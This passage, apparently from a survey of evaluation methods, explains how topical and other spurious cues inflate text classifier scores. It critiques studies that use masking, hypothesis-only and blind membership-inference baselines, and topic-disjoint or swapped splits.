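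Other stop words may reflect what a review is about. A complaint about slow service often tells a story, with more uses of "we", "they" and "had" than a recommendation of a dish. Length could also explain part of the result, because a longer review leaves more stop words behind, but it can't explain all of it. Liusie and colleagues also tried a simple formula that takes the logarithm of how much more common each stop word is in positive than in negative texts, then adds up these values for all the stop words in a text. If both classes used stop words in the same proportions, every value would be zero and length would make no difference. The formula reached 70.4% on Yelp and 64.3% on IMDB, so the classes use stop words in different proportions.

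The experiment therefore shows that stop words carry information about the label, but not whether that information reflects style, topic or opinion. Repeating it without the negations, and with the same number of stop words from every text, would help distinguish these explanations.

An ordinary classifier may also make little use of this information. When Liusie and colleagues trained BERT on full IMDB reviews and tested it on shuffled stop words, it scored only 57.7%, and the same architecture without pretraining scored 60.0%. On tweets, the two networks scored 50.0% and 50.5%, so whatever they had learned about stop words from film reviews didn't carry over.

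### How much topic alone can predict

Deleting words shows how well a classifier does without them. Researchers can also estimate how well it could do using topic alone. Borah, Pylypenko and colleagues (2023) did both in *Measuring Spurious Correlation in Classification*, for a classifier that distinguishes translations from texts written directly in the same language. The classifier is meant to detect the subtle differences in grammar and word choice that translations tend to show. The data were 42,000 paragraphs from the European Parliament, half originally in German and half translated into German from Spanish. Earlier research had found that BERT relied partly on place names, because the translated speeches mentioned Spain more often.

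Borah and colleagues used topic models, programs that group texts by vocabulary without seeing their labels. They assigned each paragraph to its most probable topic and calculated

topic floor = (1/M) Σₖ max(Oₖ, Tₖ)

where M is the number of paragraphs, and Oₖ and Tₖ are the numbers of originals and translations in topic k. This is the accuracy of a rule that always guesses the more common class in a topic. In a topic with 150 originals and 50 translations, it would guess "original" and be right 75% of the time.

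With one topic model, the result ranged from 0.55 to 0.62 as the number of topics varied from 2 to 500. Another model, which set the number of topics automatically at 207, also reached 0.62. Borah and colleagues recommend using 0.62 instead of 0.5 as the baseline for this dataset. They acknowledge that a classifier may not use the topics, and that some topics may reflect real signs of translation.

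The calculation also tends to give a higher figure when there are more topics, because it picks the majority class from the same paragraphs it is scored on. If every paragraph were a topic of its own, the floor would be 1. With 207 random topics, it would be at most about 0.53, so chance explains only a small part of the 0.62. A more serious limitation is that the figure depends on how the topic model divides the texts. A topic about fishing might include both Spanish and German ports, and a classifier that used the ports would do better than the floor. The 0.62 is therefore an upper bound only for these particular topics, although Borah and colleagues call it an upper bound on what topic can predict.

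A newer experiment estimates the same quantity by removing the style and keeping the topic. *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026) reports a classifier that identified who wrote a research abstract 53.2% of the time, where chance was 0.5%. On generated abstracts that kept each paper's topic but not its author's style, it was right 31.0% of the time. If the generated abstracts contained none of the author's style, content alone was enough to reach 58% of the classifier's accuracy above chance.

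Borah and colleagues then masked names with tags for places, people and organisations. The classifier's accuracy fell from 92% to 90% when they masked only the test texts, and to 89% when they retrained it. The retained share after retraining was 93%, so the names they masked contributed little. But their name-recognition program found only 42% of the names in a hand-labelled sample, and 35% of the items it marked were wrong. "Alpen" (the Alps) was still one of the strongest signs of an original after masking. The strongest signs of a translation included past-tense verbs such as "besuchte" (visited), which fit translators' preference for a more written style. They also included "planeten" (planets) and "priester" (priest), which look like topic words.

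In a final test, they replaced every word with its part of speech, and BERT still reached 78%. This is better evidence that the classifier can detect translation itself, because a sequence of parts of speech contains no topical words such as "Spain" and the score is well above 0.62. The drop from 92% doesn't exactly measure the value of the missing words, because the researchers used a smaller BERT that they had pretrained on much less text.

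### What masking misses and what it destroys

A masked text can still reveal its topic. In the corpus of gardening and chess texts, masking the words "gardening" and "chess" would leave "soil" and "bishop", and a retrained classifier might still score 90%. Placeholders can also carry information. If one author's texts mention many people, replacing each name with a tag still shows how often names appear. BERT also learned to predict hidden words during pretraining, so it may be able to infer a masked "Finland" from a nearby "sauna". Under Halvani and Graner's check, the masking is incomplete if a separate classifier can identify the topics of the masked texts.

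Masking can also destroy evidence of the target property. One of the top words for German in Kumar and colleagues' lists was "also". In German, "also" means "so" or "therefore", which might lead German speakers to use the English word differently. Native-language identification is meant to detect this kind of difference. Kumar and colleagues suspect that their longer lists removed some real signs of a first language, since accuracy kept falling. Their adversarial method has the same weakness, because it treats any word typical of a language as part of the topic.

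*KCLarity at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with classifiers that judge how clearly politicians answer interview questions. Names could let a classifier rely on prior knowledge about a person, so the researchers masked them. RoBERTa's macro-F1 fell from 0.585 to 0.570 with one masking method and to 0.566 with another, drops about as large as the variation between training runs. The researchers warn that masking may have hidden whether the question and the answer referred to the same person, which helps determine whether the politician answered. The small drops therefore don't show whether the names were a shortcut.

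### Comparing with random words

Masking any words removes information and, if done only at test time, gives the classifier input unlike its training data. A drop in the score is therefore evidence about topical words only if it is larger than the drop from masking the same number of other words. Suppose a classifier scores 90% on intact texts, 75% without topical words and 84% without the same number of random words. Masking that much text accounts for six of the 15 points lost, and the other nine are specific to the topical words. If random masking also lowered the score to 75%, the experiment would give no reason to single out topical words.

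The control should remove as many word occurrences from each text as the topical mask does. Masking 20 random dictionary entries wouldn't be equivalent, because they might be too rare to change anything, or they might include "the". Random occurrences are often function words, which matter for style, so a stricter control removes words with the same part of speech and similar frequency to the topical ones. *SHELF* (Bommarito, 2026) includes a random-deletion control in a benchmark for sorting documents as a library would. One version of the test deletes terms that give away a document's label, and a "sham" version deletes the same number of random tokens from the same document.

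Kumar and colleagues had no such control. Their result is still convincing in one respect, because masking so few words caused such a large drop. But they chose the words most strongly associated with the labels, and masking such words should hurt any classifier that uses vocabulary, whether or not the words are topical. Masking random words for comparison can't correct for this. Masking non-topical words that predict the label equally well could, although there may not be enough of them. The evidence that topic was responsible comes from the place names in the lists. The problem grows with the length of the list, and the list in the fake-news audit described later has 1,000 words.

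### Masking with newer models

Masking most of a text suits older methods that count words or characters better than it suits neural language models. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026) applied POSNoise to all its non-neural methods but not to the neural ones, because its placeholders would disrupt what those models had learned about words in pretraining.

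Kim, Zhang and Jurgens (2025), in *Leveraging Multilingual Training for Authorship Representation*, measured the effect of masking only the training texts. Their model, based on RoBERTa, learns to give similar vectors to texts by the same author. They counted how often the right author was among the model's eight highest-ranked candidates.

| Training texts | Kinds of text seen in training | New kinds of text |
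|---|---|---|
| Intact | 22.6% | 14.6% |
| Only stop words kept | 10.3% | 7.9% |
| Proper nouns masked | 19.1% | 13.0% |
| Random content words masked | 24.7% | 16.2% |

Kim and colleagues attribute the poor results for the two fixed kinds of masking to the mismatch between masked training texts and intact test texts. Borah and colleagues found that such a mismatch did not hurt results when they trained on masked names and tested on intact ones, but names are a small part of a text. A model trained only on stop words is tested on many words that were missing from its training texts.

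Random masking at a rate of 20% did best. The program treats the most common tokens as function words and hides some of the others, choosing different ones at each step. The model therefore can't depend on any single content word, but it still sees most of them and can learn which ones an author prefers. However, the improvement may come from the more varied training examples this creates, which often help by themselves, rather than from reduced reliance on topic. Masking a random selection of all words, including function words, at the same overall rate would show how much of the gain depends on choosing content words.

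## Baselines that never see the text they would need

A partial-input baseline is a classifier trained and tested without the part of the input that its task is supposed to require. If it still beats chance, the dataset leaks the label through the part that remains. The method is a retrained ablation that removes a whole component of the input, whereas masking removes only some words.

SNLI and MNLI test natural language inference, the task of judging how a hypothesis relates to a premise. A hypothesis such as "A man is asleep" follows from some premises and contradicts others, so a classifier given only the hypothesis should do no better than chance. If it does, the hypothesis alone carries information about the label.

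A high score from such a baseline counts against the dataset only if the label should depend on the missing text. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, point out that world knowledge can also make a label predictable. One of their example hypotheses is "Humans typically have 23 pairs of chromosomes", and someone who knows this is true might guess that a science text entails it. They consider such guesses defensible, though not in the spirit of the task, and are more concerned about accidental patterns in the data.

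### Hypotheses without premises

Crowd workers for SNLI read a photo caption (the premise) and wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely not true (the hypotheses). In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on only the words and pairs of neighbouring words in the hypotheses, without the captions. It was right 67.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MNLI, whose premises come from more varied sources, the same kind of classifier scored 53.9% on familiar genres and 52.3% on new ones, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

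The cues came from the workers' habits. To write an entailed sentence, they often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". For a neutral sentence, they added a purpose or a detail that the caption didn't mention. For a contradiction, they used words like "nobody" and "no", or described people as "sleeping", which contradicts almost any activity. "Cat" was also a sign of contradiction, probably because so many captions described dogs. Length was informative too, since half of the hypotheses with at least 12 words were neutral. The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits. Their example premise had two dogs running through a field, and the sample answers were "There are animals outdoors" for entailment and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" for neutral.

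Most of these cues aren't topical. Workers used "nobody" to make a sentence false, whatever the sentence was about. But the cues raise a score the same way a topical confound does, and a random split hides them for the same reason.

Poliak and colleagues trained a neural hypothesis-only classifier on ten datasets, and on six it beat always guessing the most common label. The largest gap was on SNLI, where it scored 69.0% against 34.3%. Program-generated hypotheses could also reveal the label. In one dataset, a program had replaced a word in each sentence, sometimes with a word that didn't fit, producing hypotheses like "That is the way the system creations". A reader can tell that this isn't a faithful paraphrase without seeing the original. In another, where a typical hypothesis was "The judge was aware of the dismissing", the classifier scored 86.6%, above the best published result of 80.6%.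 World knowledge may account for part of that score, since judges usually know what they have dismissed.

Gururangan and colleagues used their baseline to divide the SNLI test set into "easy" examples, which it had labelled correctly, and "hard" ones, which it had mislabelled. The best of three published models, which saw both sentences, scored 86.5% overall, 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. The researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on cues in the hypothesis. About 72% of the model's right answers were on easy examples, but it may have used the premise to reach many of them. A model that used only the cues the baseline used would have scored zero on the hard examples, so the 72.7% is also evidence that the model had learned to compare the sentences.

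### True and false answers without the question

TruthfulQA tests whether language models repeat common misconceptions. Its current version pairs each of 790 questions with a correct and an incorrect answer. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) tried to tell the two kinds of answer apart without the questions. They described each answer by six features: whether it opens with a negation, how many negations it contains, how much it hedges, its word count, its average word length, and how rarely it repeats words. A logistic regression on these features classified 68.9% of the answers correctly, where chance is 50%, with an AUC of 0.715. They kept both answers to each question on the same side of the train-test split.

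Negation was the strongest cue. A quarter of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. Removing the negation count lowered accuracy to 62.5%, while removing any other single feature lowered it by less than one point.

The simplicity of the six features is an advantage here, because counts of words and negations contain no factual knowledge. Namjoo and colleagues mention a language model that Chandak and colleagues fine-tuned to choose between the answers without the question, and which reached 83%. That figure is harder to interpret, because a model trained on facts about animals can identify "Bats can see" as true whatever the question was.

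Negation may still be legitimate evidence. Many TruthfulQA questions invite a false belief, so "No" is often the right way to begin an answer, as Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge. If a score is meant to show only that a model rejects popular misconceptions, relying on negation is a minor problem. It is more serious if researchers train a classifier on TruthfulQA and claim that it detects truth in general.

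One test of such classifiers used a language model to write answers to 131 new questions about misconceptions, giving the false answers the features typical of true ones. The six-feature classifier chose the false answer every time, but the design made this almost certain, so the results for probes were more informative. A probe on the language model Llama-3.2-3B, trained on TruthfulQA, chose the true answer 26.7% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing. It had evidently learned the surface cues or something closely related to them.

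They also made a cleaner version of TruthfulQA by repeatedly removing the pair of answers that contributed most to the surface cues. This left 476 pairs, on which the six-feature classifier had an AUC of 0.528. A probe trained on these pairs scored 45.0% on the reversed questions, while probes trained on random sets of 476 pairs averaged 24.2%. The smaller training set therefore doesn't explain the improvement. Five of the nine models improved significantly, but the Llama probe was still no better than guessing.

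The same six features gave an AUC of 0.973 on HaluEval QA, a benchmark for detecting hallucinations, where false answers averaged 11.2 words and true ones 2.3. On SNLI they reached only 0.591, though Gururangan and colleagues found much stronger evidence of a leak there by using the words themselves. So the result depends on what the baseline can detect as well as on the dataset. Audits described later classify fake news from metadata alone and AI-written text from surface features alone.

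### Authors from their topics

A partial-input baseline for authorship includes a text's topic but not the writing itself. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) uses one to interpret its results from a test in which language models were given a single text, with no web access or list of candidates, and asked who wrote it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the author of 55% of about 15,000 anonymous peer reviews that had never been public.

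A model might name the author of a paper just by knowing who works on the subject. To measure this, Desai and colleagues took 34 new papers on language processing that an AI-text detector had labelled human-written. They gave another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, either five keywords or the title and abstract, and asked it to name one early-career and one senior researcher working on the problem. They told the model that they weren't asking who wrote the paper. An answer counted as correct if it named any co-author.

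| What the model received | Papers for which it named an author |
|---|---|
| Five topic keywords | 12% |
| Title and abstract | 53% |
| Full text | 76% |

Chance performance is close to zero, so keywords alone achieved about 15% of the full-text performance, and the title and abstract about 70%. The full text clearly helped the model name a paper's authors. Desai and colleagues conclude that the full text, not just its topic, is necessary for this, but that is too strong for the papers whose authors the model named from the abstract.

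The comparison doesn't separate topic from style, however. An abstract summarizes the topic but is also a sample of the authors' prose, so some of the 53% could come from style. The full text adds detail about the research along with more prose, so the further 23 points could come from content, such as references to the authors' own work. In a larger set of 120 papers, Opus 5.5 named an author of 61% of those with such references and 30% of the rest. The topic versions also allowed two names, which made a match easier, but asked for experts instead of authors, which may have made it harder. The comparison used only 34 papers, so each of its percentages has a standard error of up to about 9 points.

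In another experiment, they instead kept the content and had Google's Gemini 4 Argon rewrite texts to hide the author's style. Opus 5.5's accuracy on papers fell only from 34.7% to 31.4%, so content was enough for most of its correct answers. On private peer reviews, the same rewriting lowered accuracy from about 41% to 15%. Style seems to matter much more there, although the rewriting may also have removed some distinctive content.

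Whether a model identifies people by topic or by style matters little to a reviewer who wants to remain anonymous, but it matters to a researcher who wants to claim that the model recognises people by how they write.

### Membership without the model

Membership inference means deciding whether a text was in a model's training data. People use it to look for copyrighted books or leaked test questions. A typical method checks whether the model assigns the text unusually high probability, as it might if it had been trained on the text. The evidence is supposed to come from the model, so the partial-input baseline uses the text but never queries the model.

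Companies often don't disclose their training data, so researchers had to guess which texts were in it (the "members"). WikiMIA, a widely used test set, uses Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 as members and pages about events from 2023 onwards as non-members. A model trained between those dates could have had only the first group in its training data. But the two groups describe different events, and a classifier can tell them apart by looking for "2023".

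*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) compares such blind classifiers with the best published methods on eight datasets. Some of the published results are detection rates, meaning the share of members a method finds while wrongly flagging a fixed percentage of non-members.

| Dataset | How the non-members differed | Measure | Best published method | Blind classifier |
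|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Later events | Detection rate at 5% false alarms | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | Books from 2023 or later | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal Wiki | Later articles | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Temporal arXiv | Papers from just after the cutoff | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| arXiv, all against one month | Papers from the last month only | Detection rate at 1% false alarms | 5.9% | 10.6% |
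| arXiv, one month against the next | Papers from one month later | Detection rate at 1% false alarms | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| LAION-MI | Image captions translated into English | Detection rate at 1% false alarms | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Gutenberg | Old books added to the website later | Detection rate at 1% false alarms | 18.8% | 55.1% |

On WikiMIA, a blind classifier that only checked whether the latest date in a text was before 2023 found 52.3% of members, more than the best published method. Another blind classifier, which used a bag of words, found 94.7%. For arXiv, an online collection of research papers, Das and colleagues counted a paper as a member if all the years in its citations were before 2022.

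Topic also contributed. Papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain "GPT-4", the name of a model released that month, or a label used in submissions to a conference with a March deadline. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, found a similar change in paper abstracts. Abstracts rarely contain dates, but a bag-of-words classifier still had an AUC of 0.596, and its most useful words included "training" and "github", which had become more common in recent research.

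The blind classifiers had an advantage over many published methods because they were trained on labelled members and non-members. On BookMIA, passages from the same book could appear in both the training and test sets, so a classifier could use a character's name to label a passage. When Das and colleagues put all of each author's books in either the training set or the test set, the AUC fell from 0.914 to 0.803, below the 0.880 of the best published method. The dataset still leaks the label under this stricter split.

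A published method may be detecting something real about the model even when a blind classifier outscores it, but the method's score can't establish this. To find out, researchers need members and non-members that don't differ in date or subject.

Matching the groups afterwards was difficult. The Gutenberg dataset, which Meeus helped create, contains only books first published between 1850 and 1910. But the website had changed the standard text it adds to each book, so this text showed when a book had joined the collection. Even after Meeus and colleagues cut the first and last tenth of every book, their bag-of-words classifier had an AUC of 0.889. Books added later contained fewer old spellings, such as "mediæval".

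A random split made before training solves this problem. The Pile, a public collection of training texts, has such a split, and several open models were trained only on its training portion. Meeus and colleagues sampled members and non-members from seven parts of the Pile and found that a bag-of-words classifier had AUCs between 0.48 and 0.55, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Random splits also have a weakness, because texts outside the training set (non-members) may share long passages with texts inside it. Another group had therefore removed the non-members with the most overlap. After moderate filtering, the bag-of-words classifier's AUC stayed near 0.5 except on GitHub code, where it reached 0.68. Stricter filtering raised the AUC to at least 0.73 on four of the six parts tested, because the remaining non-members were unusual texts and so differed from the members in a new way.

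Meeus and colleagues then ran published membership methods on the moderately filtered data, leaving out GitHub. Neither the older methods nor five newer ones did significantly better than guessing. This suggests that differences between the datasets had produced much of the methods' earlier success. It is stronger evidence than the blind classifiers provide, because it tests the methods themselves after removing the confound. Membership may still be detectable, since the remaining overlap makes the task harder and other models may memorise more.

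### When the baseline finds nothing

Chance performance by a partial-input baseline doesn't show that a dataset is free of artifacts. Feng and colleagues demonstrated this with code words that determined the label only in combination. In a simpler demonstration, they copied each SNLI example three times, gave each copy a different label and replaced its premise with the name of that label. A hypothesis-only classifier can only guess, because each hypothesis appears once with every label, but a classifier that is also given the premise can read the label from it.

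SNLI itself contains cues of this kind. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of entailed hypotheses consisted entirely of words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. Workers had apparently written these hypotheses by deleting words from the premise. Only a classifier that sees both sentences can use this pattern. When Feng and colleagues added the last noun of the premise to the hypothesis, a classifier solved 15% of the examples that their hypothesis-only classifier had got wrong, which gives an idea of how much cues that combine the two sentences can add.

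A dataset built to defeat partial-input baselines can still be flawed. SWAG tests whether a model can choose the most plausible continuation of a text, and its wrong answers were selected to fool a set of partial-input classifiers. BERT, which was more powerful and received the whole input, soon solved it easily. Feng and colleagues take this as a warning that a dataset may be just difficult enough to fool the classifiers used to build it.

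### When the model ignores the leak

A baseline that beats chance is evidence about the dataset, not about how another classifier reaches its answers. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger compare training a classifier to teaching a person with examples that allow cheating. If the teacher hides the necessary information, the student has to cheat, but a student who sees everything may still learn the task properly.

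The editing experiment described earlier took SNLI examples that a hypothesis-only or bag-of-words classifier had labelled correctly, and changed the premise so that a different label was right. In one example, the hypothesis was "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert". The original premise, in which she walked an ox through a green field, contradicted it. In the edited premise, the ox carried her through the Sahara, which made the hypothesis true.

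RoBERTa, trained on ordinary SNLI examples with both sentences, was right on about 73% of the 300 edited pairs, compared with 91% of the normal test set. Its accuracy fell either because the old cues now pointed to the wrong answer or because the edited examples were harder. On the edited pairs, it was right 90% of the time when the label changed from contradiction to entailment and between 76% and 78% of the time for four of the other five changes, but only 42% of the time when the label changed from neutral to entailment. The model may therefore sometimes have given the hypothesis more weight than the premise.

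Srikanth and Rudinger therefore call partial-input baselines "agnostic warning signs". *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) reports a less reassuring result: models trained on full inputs may still rely on cues in one part, depending on the task and the dataset. So the finding for RoBERTa on SNLI doesn't show how a different classifier behaves. Its users would have to change the part of the input that the baseline omits and check whether the predictions change.

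## Testing on new, swapped or leaked topics

A classifier that relies on topic should do worse when the relation between topics and labels changes. Researchers can test this without altering any text, by choosing which topics go into the training and test sets. The classifier receives ordinary sentences, so a drop in its score can't be due to unnatural input.

### Three ways to divide the topics

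Suppose four authors, A, B, C and D, have each written about gardening and chess. The table shows three ways to choose training and test texts from their work. The last column gives the accuracy of a classifier that recognises only the topic and guesses among the authors who wrote about it in the training set. Chance is 25%.

| Design | Training texts by A and B | Training texts by C and D | Test texts by A and B | Test texts by C and D | Topic-only accuracy |
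|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-topic | Gardening | Chess | Gardening | Chess | 50% |
| Topic-disjoint | Gardening | Gardening | Chess | Chess | 25% |
| Swapped | Gardening | Chess | Chess | Gardening | 0% |

In the same-topic design, the test topics also occur in training, as they do after a random split. Any confound in the corpus remains in the test, and here it narrows the choice to two authors. In the topic-disjoint design, all the test texts are on a new topic, so recognising the topic doesn't help identify the author. In the swapped design, each author's test topic is one that other authors wrote about in training. The topic-only classifier attributes A's chess texts to C or D, so it is always wrong. A classifier that used only style would score the same in all three designs if each author wrote about both topics in the same style.

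In a topic-disjoint test, words like "checkmate" are new to the classifier, and it has to classify texts without the gardening words it learned in training. In a swapped test, "checkmate" did appear in the training data, but only in texts by people other than the one who wrote the test text.

The swapped design also makes errors easier to interpret. If the classifier mistakes A for B, topic can't be the reason, because A and B wrote about the same topic in training, but if it mistakes A for C, topic may be the reason. A topic-disjoint test doesn't separate these two kinds of error.

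### Topic errors and style errors

Altakrori, Cheung and Fung (2021), in *The Topic Confusion Task*, used the swapped design to find out which methods of identifying authors depend on topic. Their data were 508 *Guardian* articles by 13 authors on politics, society, the UK and the world, with up to ten articles per author on each topic. Each experiment had four steps:

1. Choose 12 authors and divide them into two groups of six.
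2. Train a classifier on the first group's articles about one topic and the second group's articles about another.
3. Adjust the classifier's settings using articles on the remaining two topics.
4. Swap the two training topics between the groups and test the classifier on the resulting articles.

They repeated this with 100 different arrangements of authors and topics. In a same-group error, the classifier picks a wrong author from the true author's group, and in a cross-group error, it picks someone from the other group.

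Most of their classifiers were linear models that used feature counts. The stylometric set had 371 features, including word lengths and the frequencies of letters, punctuation marks and function words. Other sets consisted of short sequences of words, characters or parts of speech. One combined set added stylometric features and parts of speech to word sequences from texts masked with Stamatatos's text distortion.

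They used BERT and RoBERTa in two ways. In the first, they kept the language model fixed and trained only a final layer. In the second, they trained a separate language model for each author and picked the author whose model best predicted the article's text. The table includes results from a topic-disjoint test on the same collection.

| Features or model | Correct, swapped | Same-group errors | Cross-group errors | Correct, topic-disjoint |
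|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stylometric features | 63.1% | 15.7% | 21.2% | 61.2% |
| Part-of-speech sequences | 72.0% | 11.5% | 16.6% | 71.0% |
| Character sequences | 70.1% | 6.8% | 23.2% | 77.3% |
| Word sequences | 62.5% | 7.9% | 29.6% | 77.7% |
| Masked words, stylometric features and parts of speech | 83.3% | 6.7% | 10.0% | 82.8% |
| BERT, final layer only | 33.1% | 19.9% | 47.0% | 37.5% |
| RoBERTa, final layer only | 39.8% | 13.1% | 47.1% | 51.1% |
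| BERT, one model per author | 51.6% | 8.2% | 40.2% | 67.3% |
| RoBERTa, one model per author | 57.8% | 7.1% | 35.1% | 70.8% |
| Guessing | 8.3% | 41.7% | 50.0% | 7.7% |

Stylometric features and word sequences were about equally accurate in the swapped test, but they led to different errors. With word sequences, the classifier made half as many errors between authors who had written about the same topic, but it chose an author from the wrong topic group much more often. Word sequences were also 15 points less accurate in the swapped test than in the topic-disjoint one, while stylometric features did about equally well in both. Familiar words from another author's topic therefore reduced accuracy more than unfamiliar words from a new topic.

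Altakrori and colleagues overstate the effect of topic by attributing cross-group errors to it. Every article has six wrong authors in the other group and five in its own, so a classifier that chose wrong authors at random would make 1.2 cross-group errors for every same-group error. Stylometric features have a same-group error rate of 15.7%, so the expected cross-group rate is 18.8%, and the actual rate is only 2.4 points higher. The excess is about 20 points for word sequences and 27 for RoBERTa with one model per author. These are rough estimates, since some authors are easier to confuse than others whatever the topic.

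The pretrained models did worse than word sequences, and most of their errors were cross-group. Altakrori and colleagues write that word sequences "easily outperform" them. That is fair for the versions in which only the final layer was trained, on about 120 articles, but less fair for RoBERTa with one model per author. That version was 4.7 points behind in the swapped test, where scores typically varied by about 7 points between arrangements. In the topic-disjoint test, it matched part-of-speech sequences at about 71%, but it was 14 points less accurate in the swapped test, a weakness that the topic-disjoint test missed.

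The swapped design creates its own confound, because topic always identifies the author's group in the training data. It therefore measures how readily a method picks up a topical confound, but not how much such a confound contributed to a published score on another corpus.

### Weaker and stronger links

The link between topic and label doesn't have to be all or nothing. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Style or Content?*, varied it using English translations of the Bible. The classifier had to recognise which translation a passage came from, so the translation was the style label. They measured overlap in content as

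α = 1 − I(C;S)/H(S)

where C is the identity of the passage and S is the translation. If each translation contributes different passages to the dataset, the passage reveals the translation and α is 0. If all contribute the same passages, the passage reveals nothing and α is 1.

A large version of RoBERTa, trained to distinguish two translations with no shared passages, scored 94.9% on test data with the same link between passage and translation. When the translations shared all their passages in the test data, its accuracy was 55.3%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When trained on fully shared passages (α = 1), it scored between 85.9% and 88.6% at every level of overlap in the test data. RoBERTa could therefore learn to recognise the translations by style, but didn't learn to do so well when content was enough to tell them apart. Training with a little overlap (α = 0.2) raised accuracy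 on fully shared passages to 65.4%.

Liu and colleagues also tested how much the classifiers had retained about content. They trained a probe to match each passage with the same passage in another translation, using only a classifier's internal representations. The probe succeeded more than 70% of the time for classifiers trained without overlap but less than 10% of the time for those trained with full overlap. This supports the explanation that the second group had stopped relying on content. But few corpora offer the same content in several styles, so researchers can rarely repeat the experiment on the data they want to test.

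Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth over Tricks*, applied a similar idea to misinformation. They assigned topics to texts in 16 datasets, then chose training and test sets that differed in how topic related to truth. For comparison, they trained each classifier on a random set of the same size. With DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, changing this relation lowered accuracy on 12 datasets, left it unchanged on two and raised it on two. The largest drop was from 80.7% to 35.1%, on the Tianchi dataset. On a collection of celebrity news, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 78.9%.

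These results suggest that topical shortcuts are common in misinformation datasets but not universal. The individual figures are less reliable because the test sets may have been small. The celebrity scores, for example, match 12 and 15 correct answers out of 19, and all the other percentages also fit test sets of fewer than 80 texts.

### New topics that aren't new

A topic-disjoint split works only if the training and test topics really are different. *Addressing Topic Leakage in Cross-Topic Evaluation for Authorship Verification* (Sawatphol, Udomcharoenchaikit and Nutanong, 2024) examines a collection of fan fiction in which each text's topic label is its fandom, the story or series it is based on. A random division of fandoms could put *X-Men: Evolution* in the training set and *X-Men: The Movie* in the test set, or separate *Star Wars* from *Star Wars: The Clone Wars*. The training and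 test texts can then share characters and settings despite their different labels, a problem Sawatphol and colleagues call topic leakage.

To reduce it, they chose fandoms that were as unlike one another as possible:

1. Turn each text into a vector using SentenceBERT, a model that gives similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. Average the vectors of all the texts in each fandom.
2. Start with the fandom that is least similar, on average, to all the others.
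3. Give each remaining fandom a leakage score. This is its average similarity to the fandoms already chosen, multiplied by its highest similarity to any one of them.
4. Add the fandom with the lowest score, then repeat step 3 until there are enough fandoms.

Including the highest similarity in the score makes the procedure less likely to select a fandom that closely resembles another one. A fandom with an average similarity of 0.5 and a maximum of 0.9 scores 0.45. One with an average of 0.6 and a maximum of 0.65 scores 0.39, so it ranks ahead of the first despite its higher average.

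They chose 70 fandoms this way from about 4,000 and compared them with five random selections of 70. In each case they ran ten-fold cross-validation on authorship verification, with different fandoms in each fold. The table gives the average of four measures, including AUC and F1.

| Method | Random fandoms | Dissimilar fandoms |
|---|---|---|
| Character sequences | 0.927 | 0.926 |
| Text compression | 0.926 | 0.913 |
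| LUAR, a neural model of style | 0.889 | 0.887 |
| Content words only | 0.874 | 0.852 |
| O2D2, another neural model | 0.671 | 0.648 |

The content-word method masks the most common words and classifies texts by the rest, so it relies on topic by design. As expected, it did significantly worse on the dissimilar fandoms, and so did text compression. But leakage had inflated the scores only slightly, and the content-word method still did well on supposedly new topics. Some leakage may have remained, or the content words may have included authors' favourite verbs and adjectives, which can identify an author on any topic.

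Leakage also affected which method ranked first. Across the five random selections, character sequences had the better average rank in two, text compression had the better one in two, and they tied in the other. On the dissimilar fandoms, character sequences had an average rank of 1.2, against 1.9 for text compression. A researcher who used only one random selection could therefore have chosen text compression, which depends more on topic.

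Sawatphol and colleagues measured how stable the rankings were by correlating the order of the five methods across folds. The correlation averaged 0.92 for the dissimilar fandoms and 0.86 for the random ones. Exchanging two neighbouring methods in a list of five lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.9, so the improvement is equivalent to about half an exchange. The improvement also depended on the number of fandoms. With 100 dissimilar fandoms instead of 70, the correlation was only 0.84. A larger set has to include fandoms that are more similar to each other, but a smaller set leaves less data for training.

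### Reddit users in new forums

The same problem can affect tests on Reddit, where researchers often treat each forum, or subreddit, as a topic. In *Consistent yet Contextual*, Yadav, Jiang and colleagues (2026) developed a method that allows each author to have several typical styles. They tested it on 2,669 people who had written in at least ten subreddits, and held out some of each person's subreddits for the test. The right author was among the eight highest-ranked candidates 68.4% of the time, compared with 75.1% for a random split. Both splits had the same number of texts per author, so a smaller training set does not explain the difference.

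Yadav and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't rely solely on topical cues from particular subreddits. The small drop supports this, but it may understate the role of topic, because an author's training and test subreddits could cover the same subject, such as programming. The subreddits were divided separately for each author, so one author's test subreddit could be in another author's training set, as in the swapped design. This could make the test harder than an ordinary topic-disjoint one.

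Desai and colleagues found a sharper limit when language models had to name Reddit users from memory. Claude Opus 5.5 named the user behind 17% of recent comments, but it didn't identify any accounts that were new to the subreddit. It may have relied on knowing who usually writes about a subject. The newcomers may also have written less overall, giving the model fewer chances to learn their style.

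### Emotions and the topic of death

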